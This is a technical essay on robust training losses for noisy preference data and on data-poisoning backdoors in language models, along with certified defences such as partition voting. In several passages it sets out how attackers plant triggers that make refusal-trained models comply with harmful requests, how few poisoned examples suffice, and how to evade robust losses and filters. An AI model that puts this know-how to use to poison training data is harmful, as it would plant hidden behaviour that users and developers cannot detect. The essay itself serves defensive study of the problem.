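At γ = 2, the default in the experiments, the loss is −3p² + 2p³. The losses for a pair and its flipped version, where 1 − p replaces p, sum to −1 for any p, so the loss is symmetric in the sense Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry used for label noise. As with mean absolute error, the parameters that minimise the clean loss also minimise the noisy one, as long as the flips are random and affect fewer than half of the pairs. This guarantee doesn't depend on tail contamination or a redescending influence function,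 and it probably explains the results with random flips better than either does. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds a rival method, SymPO, on symmetric losses. It also proves that for preference pairs, noise with different error rates for the two labels is equivalent to noise with a single rate.

The best fit depends heavily on the exponent γ. If 40% of the pairs in a group that the model cannot tell apart are flipped, DPO gives the correct preference a probability of 60%. So does Hölder-DPO at γ = 1, where the loss is the Brier score minus a constant. At γ = 2, the probability keeps rising towards 100%. If Hölder-DPO used the exact two-term sum instead of its approximation, the probability would settle at 60% for every γ, so the approximation seems to help against random flips.

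### Estimating the share of flipped pairs

Hölder-DPO is also meant to estimate how many pairs are flipped and to identify them. It uses Kanamori and Fujisawa's enlarged model, in which a multiplier ξ represents the clean share of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues choose the density power divergence because the gamma-divergence is unaffected by such a multiplier and so can't be used to estimate it. But their training loss doesn't contain ξ. They compute it from the fitted model afterwards, and could do the same after training with the gamma loss.

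With the same approximation as before, the estimate of ξ is the average of p^γ divided by the average of p^(1+γ). This ratio always exceeds 1, because p is below 1, and would imply a negative share of flipped pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of p, which gives

ε̂ = 1 − mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)).

The algorithm trains with the Hölder-DPO loss, computes ε̂, and flags that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest p. It needs no verified labels.

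The estimate is exact if the model gives every correct pair a probability of 1 and every flipped pair 0. In general, it measures how unequal the probabilities are. Suppose 40% of the pairs are flipped, and the model gives correct pairs 0.8 and flipped ones 0.2. At γ = 2, the estimate is 28%. Now suppose no pair is flipped, but half are clear cases, which the model gives 0.9, and half are close calls, which it gives 0.5. The estimate is then 13% at γ = 2 and 21% at γ = 6.

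### Tests with random flips

The first experiment fine-tuned GPT2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. Fujisawa and colleagues generated four continuations from the first 20 tokens of each review and scored them with SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier whose scores they treated as the true preferences. From the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, they took 10,000, flipped the preference labels of 10% to 40% at random, and trained on the result. Over ten runs, Hölder-DPO achieved a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, and its reward fell only slightly as the share of flipped labels grew. Its estimate of that share was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off.

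The next table shows the results with 40% of the preference pairs flipped. The last two columns are calculated from the reported estimates and precision, where precision is the share of flagged pairs that really were flipped.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share flipped | Precision | Flipped pairs found | Flipped share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
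| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

The reward hardly changes with γ from 2 upwards but is lower at γ = 1, which is consistent with the best-fit calculation. Detection depends on γ much more. At the default setting, nearly every flagged pair is a real flip, but the algorithm misses almost half of the flips. At γ = 6, precision is lower, but the cleaned dataset is much better because the algorithm removes far more flipped pairs. A developer who didn't know that 40% of the pairs were flipped would have no obvious reason to choose 6 over 2.

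The second experiment used Golden HH, a curated version of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with 42,500 training examples. The base models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both, and with Phi-2 it was the only method whose responses beat the dataset's preferred responses more than half the time. It also detected flipped pairs almost perfectly. Detection was probably easy here, because GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses in Golden HH. If the rejected ones come from weaker models, style alone may reveal which response in a pair should be preferred.

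The largest models had 8 and 12 billion parameters. Fujisawa and colleagues tuned them with low-rank adaptation on OASST1, a set of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the preference pairs flipped.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The win rate is about five points higher than with DPO, which is a modest gain for such heavy noise. It is less than three points higher than with Dr. DPO. The judge for the dialogue experiments was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

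### Is a quarter of Anthropic's data mislabelled?

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's original HH dataset without adding any flips. They estimated that about 25% of the pairs were flipped, in line with earlier reports of inconsistent feedback in the dataset. Removing the pairs it flagged raised the win rate of every method they tried. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data also beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data, so the loss may be more useful for finding suspicious pairs than for training the final model.

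However, the 25% figure is hard to interpret. On IMDb, the same estimator returned 24% when the true rate was 40%, and pairs with responses of similar quality can produce a substantial estimate even when no labels are wrong. Nobody knows the true labels for HH, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the flagged pairs are mislabelled.

The two labels that the paper presents as flipped may be correct. In one example, a user asks how to take cocaine, and in the other, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses in each pair go along with the request, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the more informative response is more helpful. But the dataset is also supposed to teach harmlessness, and an annotator who cared about that would have made the same choices. If annotators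 chose the more helpful response in most pairs, the pairs where they chose the more cautious one will look improbable and the filter will remove them. A higher win rate would not reveal this loss if the judge also favours informative answers.

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the majority opinion in the dataset as the target and treats minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as reducing toxicity, but inappropriate for deliberation or forming opinions.

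### Close calls and systematic flips

The redescending property concerns a margin that goes to minus infinity, and many real disagreements are far from that limit. If 70% of annotators would prefer one response, a correct model gives the opposite preference a probability of 30%. At γ = 2, the factor σ(g)^γ is 0.09 for a dissenting label and 0.49 for a majority label, so the dissenting label still has about a fifth of the majority label's weight. With a 55 to 45 split, it has two thirds. Tail contamination requires the weights of dissenting labels to be close to zero, so annotators must be almost unanimous about every pair. The IMDb test came closer to this than most real data would, because pairs with similar scores had been removed.

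At the default γ, pairs with a margin of zero have the most influence on training. The best fit sides fully with the majority, so a 55 to 45 preference in a group of similar pairs becomes near certainty if training continues for long enough. The detection step may then flag the 45% in the minority as errors.

The flips added in these experiments were all random, as in the noise tests of *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) and many other papers. Systematic flips are harder to correct for. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH data after flipping pairs by response length, so that shorter responses were labelled as better. When 20% or more of the pairs were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO.

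This resembles GCE's failure to separate trucks from automobiles. Suppose the longer response is truly better in half of the pairs, and someone flips the labels on 20% of all pairs, choosing only from that half. The shorter response is then labelled the winner in 70% of the dataset. A model that first learns to prefer short responses will assign low probability to the labels in the remaining 30%, and a redescending loss will remove most of those pairs' weight even though all of them are labelled correctly. Hölder-DPO has a similar loss and the same starting point, so it probably has the same weakness.

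*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) proposes a loss for cases where some preference labels are more likely to be flipped than others, depending on the example. An attacker can also choose which pairs to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a trimmed version of DPO for that case.

### Results on ordinary data and later methods

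Robust losses have shown little benefit on data without added noise. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 49.8% of a set of mathematics problems after DPO, 50.7% after cDPO and 50.9% after a robust variant. With five runs of each method, neither gain over DPO was statistically significant. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reported that Dr. DPO did worse than DPO on a public health task without added noise, scoring 40.0 against 55.0. With a low level of added noise, Dr. DPO did better, scoring 54.8 against 45.0.

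*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) handles close calls by allowing for ties as well as correct and flipped labels. It compares each pair's margin with a running average and divides the pair's weight among these three possibilities. The "correct" part contributes the ordinary DPO loss, the "flipped" part contributes the same loss with the responses swapped, and the "tie" part contributes a penalty on large margins in either direction. Hölder-DPO can only reduce the weight of a flipped pair, whereas PLC-DPO also learns from the reversed preference. Training begins with plain DPO because the margins carry no information at first.

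Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next best method won 55.5%. In the main results, which use a standard preference dataset without added flips, Dr. DPO won an average of 49.8% of comparisons with DPO, so it was no improvement there. Those results cover eight rival methods but not Hölder-DPO, so they do not independently check it. PLC-DPO relies on the model's own margins to decide which labels are wrong. If the model learns to prefer short responses early in training, PLC-DPO may reverse correct labels that favour long responses and train on the reversed labels, rather than just ignoring them.

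## What happens when an attacker chooses the examples?

Unlike an annotator who marks the wrong response by mistake, an attacker can study the training loss and choose the inputs, labels and number of copies to exploit it. Much of the theory of the gamma-divergence assumes tail contamination, meaning that the correct model gives bad data a probability close to zero. The theory also requires enough clean data to determine what the model should do on the inputs that the bad data affect. An attacker can violate both conditions, and can also make the poisoned examples so easy to learn that a robust loss soon gives them high weight.

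### Plausible examples keep their pull

A redescending loss does little against bad labels to which the model assigns moderate probability, because those examples have the most influence on training. Each example's weight depends on its own probability, regardless of how many similar examples the dataset holds, so an attacker can shift the model further by adding more such examples.

Some attacks work without improbable labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to inputs that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. A trained model gives these labels a high probability, so generalised cross-entropy (GCE) treats them almost exactly as cross-entropy does. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, using a faint high-frequency pattern as the trigger. After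 ordinary training, the attack success rate was 99% with 5% of the images poisoned and 70% with 0.3% poisoned.

An attacker can use the target language model to write the poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German whenever a question contained a trigger. They had GPT-3.5-turbo translate the answers to keep the German as close as possible to its own output. A robust loss applied to each token would give most of those tokens nearly full weight, but it would still discount the token where the answer switches to German, and the backdoor depends on that token.

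An attacker can weaken this remaining protection by mixing easy and hard cases. Suppose the backdoor is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Suppose also that complying and refusing are the only two labels, and that the trigger adds the same amount v to the score for complying on every request. If the model firmly refuses a request, with a score of −7 and a 0.09% chance of complying, v has to reach 7 to make complying as likely as refusing. The table shows how long this takes for a fixed total number of poisoned examples, in the units of the earlier memorisation calculation.

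| Requests in the poisoned examples | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All at −7 | 8 | 196 |
| Equal parts at −1, −3, −5 and −7 | 16 | 47 |

The model would comply 27% of the time with the requests at −1, so these have substantial weight from the start. Training on them raises v, which makes the model more likely to comply with the requests it refuses more firmly, so those gain weight too. Since the time falls in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, an attacker who uses only requests the model firmly refuses must plant about 24 times as many under GCE as under cross-entropy. With the mix, the factor is about three. The attacker needs only a rough idea of which requests the model almost accepts, and could get it from a similar public model. The calculation ignores every effect of training except the one on v.

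Choosing the limit on influence with an attacker in mind does not remove the problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse a regression that clips large values at a threshold τ. Their clean data have heavy tails, so rare large values carry useful information, and the bad labels grow in proportion to τ. Suppose that clean values exceed u with probability u^(−κ), where κ is above 1. Clipping then changes the clean average by about τ^(1−κ), and a share ε of bad data changes it by about ετ. The two are equal at

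τ = ε^(−1/κ), where each is about ε^(1−1/κ).

For κ = 2 and ε = 0.01%, the error is of order 1%, a hundred times the share of bad data. Lowering the threshold would lose more information from clean examples, while raising it would give poisoned examples more influence. The exponents may differ for a redescending loss, which returns the influence of extreme examples to zero, whereas clipping holds it constant beyond the threshold. But a loss that discounts rare values must make a similar compromise whenever some of them are correct and important.

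### No clean label contradicts a trigger

If k poisoned examples and c clean ones contain the trigger, the contamination proportion on triggered inputs is

ε(x) = k / (k + c).

ε(x) does not depend on the size of the rest of the dataset. In the earlier case of 200 poisoned examples and an odd phrase, it is 1 whether the dataset holds a thousand examples or a billion.

A few clean examples that happen to contain the phrase hardly help. With 20 of them, ε(x) is still 91%. A network that can set its output freely on such inputs would give the attacker's response a probability of 91% under cross-entropy and 99.95% under GCE with q = 0.7, because GCE raises the probability of the majority response, whether it is clean or poisoned. The developer would need more than 200 clean examples containing the phrase to outnumber the poisoned ones, and would have to include them without knowing what the phrase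 is.

Clean examples can still constrain the model if it has no way to treat triggered inputs differently. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when a model does have a way. One example is a linear classifier that labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where clean inputs occupy only some of the available dimensions and the trigger adds a vector η orthogonal to all of them. Changing the weights to w + cη leaves the classifier's answer on every clean input the same, whatever c is. If c is large enough and has the right sign, the new classifier gives the attacker's label on triggered inputs. The two classifiers therefore have the same accuracy on clean data, whether it comes from the training set or is new.

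Manoj and Blum prove that with enough poisoned examples, a learner who finds a classifier with no training errors will very probably have learned the backdoor. If there are many more dimensions than the clean data occupy, the attacker doesn't need to know which ones are free, because a randomly chosen direction will usually work. To describe the vulnerability of other kinds of model, they define a memorisation capacity, which is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which the model could assign any labels without changing its answers on ordinary data.

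A robust loss does not reduce the model's capacity to fit poisoned examples. As with memorised label errors, the loss is lowest when the model fits every example, so a robust loss can prevent the backdoor only by stopping training from reaching that minimum. Restricting the model may be more effective. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is small and the learner limits the size of the weights, no classifier can fit a sufficiently poisoned dataset with a large margin, so the attack can be detected from the poor fit.

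The same gap appears in calculations based on small ε. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around the clean optimum, the parameters move by approximately

−εH⁻¹g,

where H is the curvature of the clean loss and g the difference between the average gradients on poisoned and clean data. The loss on clean data then rises only in proportion to ε². But a trigger that never occurs in clean data corresponds to a direction in which H is zero, so the theorem does not apply. If a share r of the clean data contains the trigger, the curvature in that direction is of order r and the shift is of order ε/r, which again compares poisoned with clean triggered examples.

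Halder and colleagues also trained language models on data with random corruption. The harm to clean performance followed a power law rather than the ε² rule, with a fractional exponent that changed with model size and training time. They measured the loss of quality on clean text, not attack success, so their scaling law describes general sabotage and does not predict how many examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor.

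### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards.

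The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across sizes, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and planted examples in which it complied if the request contained three invented Latin-sounding words. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. They summarise the results with a fitted curve,

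attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

for n examples in total and k poisoned ones. According to this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit almost as well. In the experiments with German answers, GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

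The argument from ε(x) may explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In a single pass through the data with a constant learning rate, each poisoned example enters one batch and pushes the model once towards the attacker's response. Extra clean examples add steps, but if none contains the trigger, few of those steps push directly against the backdoor. The total push then depends on k, not n. If the learning rate falls during training, poison near the end should have less effect, and Souly and colleagues found that it did.

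Clean data still matter somewhat, because all examples update the same parameters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end, with a constant learning rate, the attack required more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples than after 1,000. They do not have a good explanation for this.

Ordinary evaluation would miss these backdoors. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all the requests without it. It also refused 93% of requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger. It scored 75% on easy science questions, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison. Both had fallen from 95%, partly because they no longer answered in the required format.

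These results make guarantees stated in terms of ε less useful against backdoors. A breakdown point of one third is about 200,000 times larger than a poisoned fraction of 0.00016%, so an estimator with that breakdown point may not be safe from these attacks. A guarantee that 1% of bad data can do only limited harm would allow 1,000 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, more than ten times what the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed. The number allowed also grows with the dataset, while the number an attacker needs hardly changes. A useful guarantee against backdoors would have to bound the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

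Manoj and Blum's theorem is realistic in one respect, because the number of poisoned examples it requires does not depend on the amount of clean data. But that number grows with the flexibility of the model class, and for a linear classifier it is proportional to the number of dimensions. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that 250 documents were enough to poison models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than twenty. The theorem covers every learner that fits the training data, so it may greatly overstate how many examples an attacker needs against an actual training algorithm.

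### GCE can speed up an easy backdoor

Robust losses rely on the model assigning lower probability to bad examples than to good ones. Backdoor attacks often reverse this order early in training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 images with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a network on each poisoned dataset with cross-entropy. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones for all nine attacks, and for six of them the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The network learned the more successful attacks faster. With two of the attacks that work on the network's internal features, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly, but still faster than on clean images.

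A trigger is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every poisoned image and always goes with the same label, but a network has to combine many features that vary from picture to picture to recognise a cat. Once the network has learned the trigger, GCE gives poisoned examples more weight than hard images with correct labels. With q = 0.7, a poisoned label to which the network assigns a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.96, while a correct label with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.20. Cross-entropy would give them equal weight.

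Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used this property on purpose in *Learning from Failure*. They studied datasets in which an irrelevant feature nearly always agrees with the label, such as handwritten digits where each digit has its own colour. When 99% of the training images followed the colour rule, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50% on test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to recognise the colours was unaffected by the digits. The misleading feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended one, in which case the network learned it first.

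To correct the bias, Nam and colleagues trained one network to be as biased as possible and a second to concentrate on the examples that were difficult for the first. They used GCE for the biased network because its weighting of examples reinforces whatever the network has already learned. When 99.5% of the digits followed the colour rule, the second network scored 63%, compared with 35% for ordinary training.

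Later work confirms that GCE has this effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports that its method worked better when the deliberately biased models were trained with GCE instead of cross-entropy. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), the misleading feature was the source of the X-rays. A network trained with GCE quickly fitted the images whose source correctly suggested the diagnosis, and had a much higher loss on the others.

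A trigger appears in only a small share of the examples, whereas colour predicts the label in nearly all the digit images. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed that GCE can amplify the rarer feature too. They attached a small classifier to the first layer of BERT and RoBERTa to absorb the backdoor, so that the main model would not learn it. Simple features such as individual words are available at that layer, but the meaning of a sentence mostly is not. Using RoBERTa-base, they trained the classifier with GCE on film reviews, 5% of them poisoned, and varied q from 0.1 to 0.7. As q rose, the classifier learned the poisoned examples faster and its loss on the clean ones increased. Very large values of q made training unstable.

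GCE could speed up learning of the trigger even though its weight never exceeds 1. The reviews have only two labels, so a new classifier starts by giving poisoned and clean labels about the same probability, and therefore about the same weight. When the poisoned labels become more probable, their share of the total gradient grows. An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size, so a larger share probably means larger steps towards the trigger.

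The experiment does not show that GCE would speed up the backdoor in a whole language model. Tang and colleagues chose the first layer because the original task is hard to learn there. They cite Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that a complete pretrained model learns the original task before the backdoor. The deeper layers already contain the features the task needs, which removes much of the trigger's advantage.

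### Triggers that the network learns late

An attacker can also weaken or disguise a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested an attack with cover samples, which are training images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. These samples lower ε(x) below 1 and give the network conflicting evidence about the trigger, so it learns the clean images first.

Li, Koren and colleagues' filter, which flags the examples with the lowest loss after a few passes through the training data, shows the change of order. Guo and colleagues set it to flag 5% of CIFAR-10, so flagging images at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones.

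| Attack | Caught with 5% poisoned | Caught with 0.3% poisoned | Undefended success at 5% | Undefended success at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pattern | 95% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Blended image with cover samples | 0% | 0% | 82% | 51% |

The filter did worse than chance in three of the four cases, which suggests that the poisoned images had a higher loss than typical clean ones at that stage. Cover samples help disguise the attack but lower its success rate. The network learned the visible pattern at 0.3% late but almost perfectly, so that attack lost little of its success rate.

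*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, found that networks usually learned poisoned images faster than clean ones, and that the difference grew with the strength of the trigger and the share of poisoned data. The change can be abrupt. For one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a low-loss filter selected 500 images, of which none were poisoned when 5% of the data was poisoned, but all were when the share was 10%.

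A redescending loss can help if the network learns the trigger late, because by then it has learned from the clean images that the poisoned labels are improbable. Li, Xia and colleagues tested this in the same paper as their label-noise experiments. They added a trigger to 100 training images, 0.2% of the total, and changed the labels of those images to the target class. The trigger was either local, covering a small part of the image, or global, covering all of it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last row is their own loss, in which q rises to 1.5 during training and an added term rewards confident predictions.

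| Loss | CIFAR-10, local | CIFAR-10, global | CIFAR-100, local | CIFAR-100, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.9 | 68.2 | 96.1 | 49.4 |
| GCE | 0.7 | 38.6 | 98.8 | 29.5 |
| Rising q | 0.2 | 29.5 | 0.4 | 17.0 |

On CIFAR-10, GCE stopped the local trigger almost completely, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack succeeded against GCE, which did slightly worse than cross-entropy. The loss with a rising q stopped the local trigger on both datasets. Both robust losses reduced the global trigger's success rate, but not to near zero.

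The difference between the two datasets may come from q. Li, Xia and colleagues do not report q for these runs, but in their label-noise tests they used 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. A label that starts at a probability of 0.001 takes roughly three times as long to fit with q at 0.9 as with q at 0.7.

The success of the rising q on CIFAR-100 supports this explanation. In the label-noise tests on that dataset, q started at 0.6 and passed 0.7 after about a ninth of the training. If the network could learn the trigger quickly at q = 0.7, it should also have learned it during that first ninth, when q was lower. More likely, GCE with a fixed q only delayed the backdoor, and 150 passes through the data gave the network enough time to learn it. The rising q was too high by that stage for the network to do so.

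The conflicting results therefore depend on whether the network learns the trigger or the clean task first. If it learns the trigger first, it assigns high probability to the poisoned labels and GCE reinforces them. If it first learns from the clean examples that those labels are improbable, GCE reduces the weight of the poison and delays the backdoor. The attacker can influence which happens through the strength of the trigger and the number of copies. An attacker who expects a robust loss has reason to use a conspicuous trigger and many copies, although this also makes the poison easier for low-loss filters to find.

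### The race in fine-tuning

A pretrained language model starts this race with an advantage if it can already do the clean task. Before fine-tuning, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests gives a compliant answer a low probability, with or without an unfamiliar phrase in the prompt, so a robust loss gives less weight to the opening of that answer from the first training step. A classifier with a new output layer lacks this advantage, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Without a defence, all four of their attacks on RoBERTa-base succeeded 100% of the time.

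Neither Tang and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues trained a whole language model on poisoned data with a redescending loss. Tang and colleagues used GCE only for the small module and trained the main classifier with a weighted cross-entropy. Li, Xia and colleagues measured attack success directly, but on image classifiers trained from scratch.

Souly and colleagues' tests of the learning rate allow a rough estimate of what such a loss might achieve. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a 4.5-fold increase. In the earlier memorisation calculation, GCE with q = 0.7 slowed learning by a factor of 23 for a response with a starting probability of 0.001. If slowing only the poisoned examples works much like lowering the learning rate, the attacker would need five or six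 times as many, perhaps 300 to 500 instead of 50 to 90. If the number had to rise in full proportion to the delay, it would be one or two thousand. Either figure would be lower if the poisoned responses were more probable to begin with.

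## Which other defences limit the effect of chosen examples?

A robust loss may raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum. Some other defences do guarantee one, but they require a lot of computation. Others need less computation and rely on signs that an example is poisoned.

| Defence | What it limits | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
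| Voting between models trained on separate data | The number of bad examples that can leave an answer unchanged | Models trained on clean data ignore the trigger | Many models, each with little data |
| Voting between models trained on random, noisy samples | The same | The trigger changes the input only slightly | Thousands of models |
| Filtering by gradient | The harm to performance on clean data | Clean gradients vary little in every direction | A gradient for every example |
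| Dropping examples that are learned too easily | Nothing guaranteed | The network learns the trigger before the task | The easiest clean examples |

### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate shards, trains one classifier on each and takes the most common answer. Each example's shard depends only on a hash of that example, so adding or deleting one example affects only one classifier.

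The proof pessimistically assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a shard's vote. Suppose that 20 classifiers vote on an email, 16 for "spam" and 4 for "not spam". Each vote the attacker flips narrows the lead by two. Five poisoned examples can at most reduce the result to 11–9, which is still "spam", but a sixth could produce a tie. In general, a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes certifies the answer against k added or deleted examples. In the email example, this also means that if the training set already contains up to five planted examples, the ensemble would have given the same answer without them.

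This guarantee suits backdoors because it depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. It also applies to each input separately, including inputs with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not already work on models trained without poison.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Harder tasks need larger shards, which leaves fewer votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit. If a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner available on each shard comes within a constant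 factor of the best possible defence.

Because of that condition, a robust loss that needs twice as much data for the same accuracy would halve the number of shards and roughly halve the certificate. Its resistance to poison would not offset this, because the certificate already counts any shard with one bad example as lost.

In practice, one bad example rarely corrupts a model. On the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments, an attack reaches an 80% success rate with about 34 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000. If the developer splits that set into 20 shards of 5,000, the attacker needs about 32 poisoned examples in each shard by the same curve, or more than 600 in total. An attacker who can predict the hash could target just 11 shards and would need about 350. The certificate covers at most nine poisoned examples. A robust loss might further raise the number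 needed in practice by making each shard's model learn the backdoor more slowly, as long as the models still learn the task.

### Votes on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition voting to generated text, where changing one token changes the context for all later ones. The models vote on each token, and all of them continue from the winning token.

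Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties. An output is stable if the attacker cannot change it, and valid if the attacker cannot make it a particular harmful one. Validity is often easier to guarantee. If 20 models vote 12 to 8 between two harmless tokens, an attacker could change the output by switching two votes to create a tie. To bring a harmful token with no votes into a tie for first place, the attacker would have to switch at least seven votes, taking some from each of the harmless tokens.

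Their largest test used an assistant that chooses between 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single GPU, however, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the guaranteed minimum for the median test case to 163 poisoned examples.

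The certificates were much weaker for preference data. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data into 20 shards and trained with DPO. Under plain voting, the guaranteed part of a response averaged about six tokens with one changed example. With nine changed examples, the maximum possible with 20 shards, it averaged half a token or less. Their reported validity of above 90% at nine changes comes from a collective certificate, which bounds how many prompts in a batch the same poisoned examples can affect.

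They then manipulated 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as a politician or a company. For OLMo-1B with Donald Trump as the subject, attack success fell from 35.7% with a single model to 1.5% with the ensemble. It fell in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature, and the highest rate with the ensemble was 5.7%.

No certificate covers this result, because 10% of the dataset is thousands of pairs. Voting may explain much of the drop. If each of 20 models independently followed the attacker 35.7% of the time, a majority would do so only about 6% of the time, and the models would also have to agree on the wording. Voting would not weaken an attack that succeeded almost every time in each shard. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Their certificate applies to a triggered prompt under the condition given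 above, but they did not test one.

### Certificates based on f-divergences

A developer can also train each model on a random sample of the data, instead of a fixed shard, and add random noise to the examples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify the average vote of such models. They also add noise to the test input to obscure any trigger it may contain.

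An f-divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities. Wei and Liu used this family as a training objective, while Rose and Oprea use an f-divergence to measure how far poisoning can move the distribution of the randomised training sets and test inputs. If that distribution moves only a little, the average vote can move only a little. The models do not minimise this divergence in training, and the certificate holds whatever loss they train on.

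If 50 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random draws, a model has a 39% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example. The total variation distance, another f-divergence, is therefore at most 0.39. The poison can lower the leading label's vote share by up to 0.39 and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the answer is safe only if the lead exceeds 0.79.

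Now suppose the attacker can move each poisoned image by a distance of at most 0.5, and the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel. The noise hides much of the change, and the bound falls to 0.16, so a lead of 0.33 is enough. If the attacker also adds a trigger of size 0.5 to the test image, the bound rises to 0.45. Rose and Oprea obtain better certificates by using other f-divergences.

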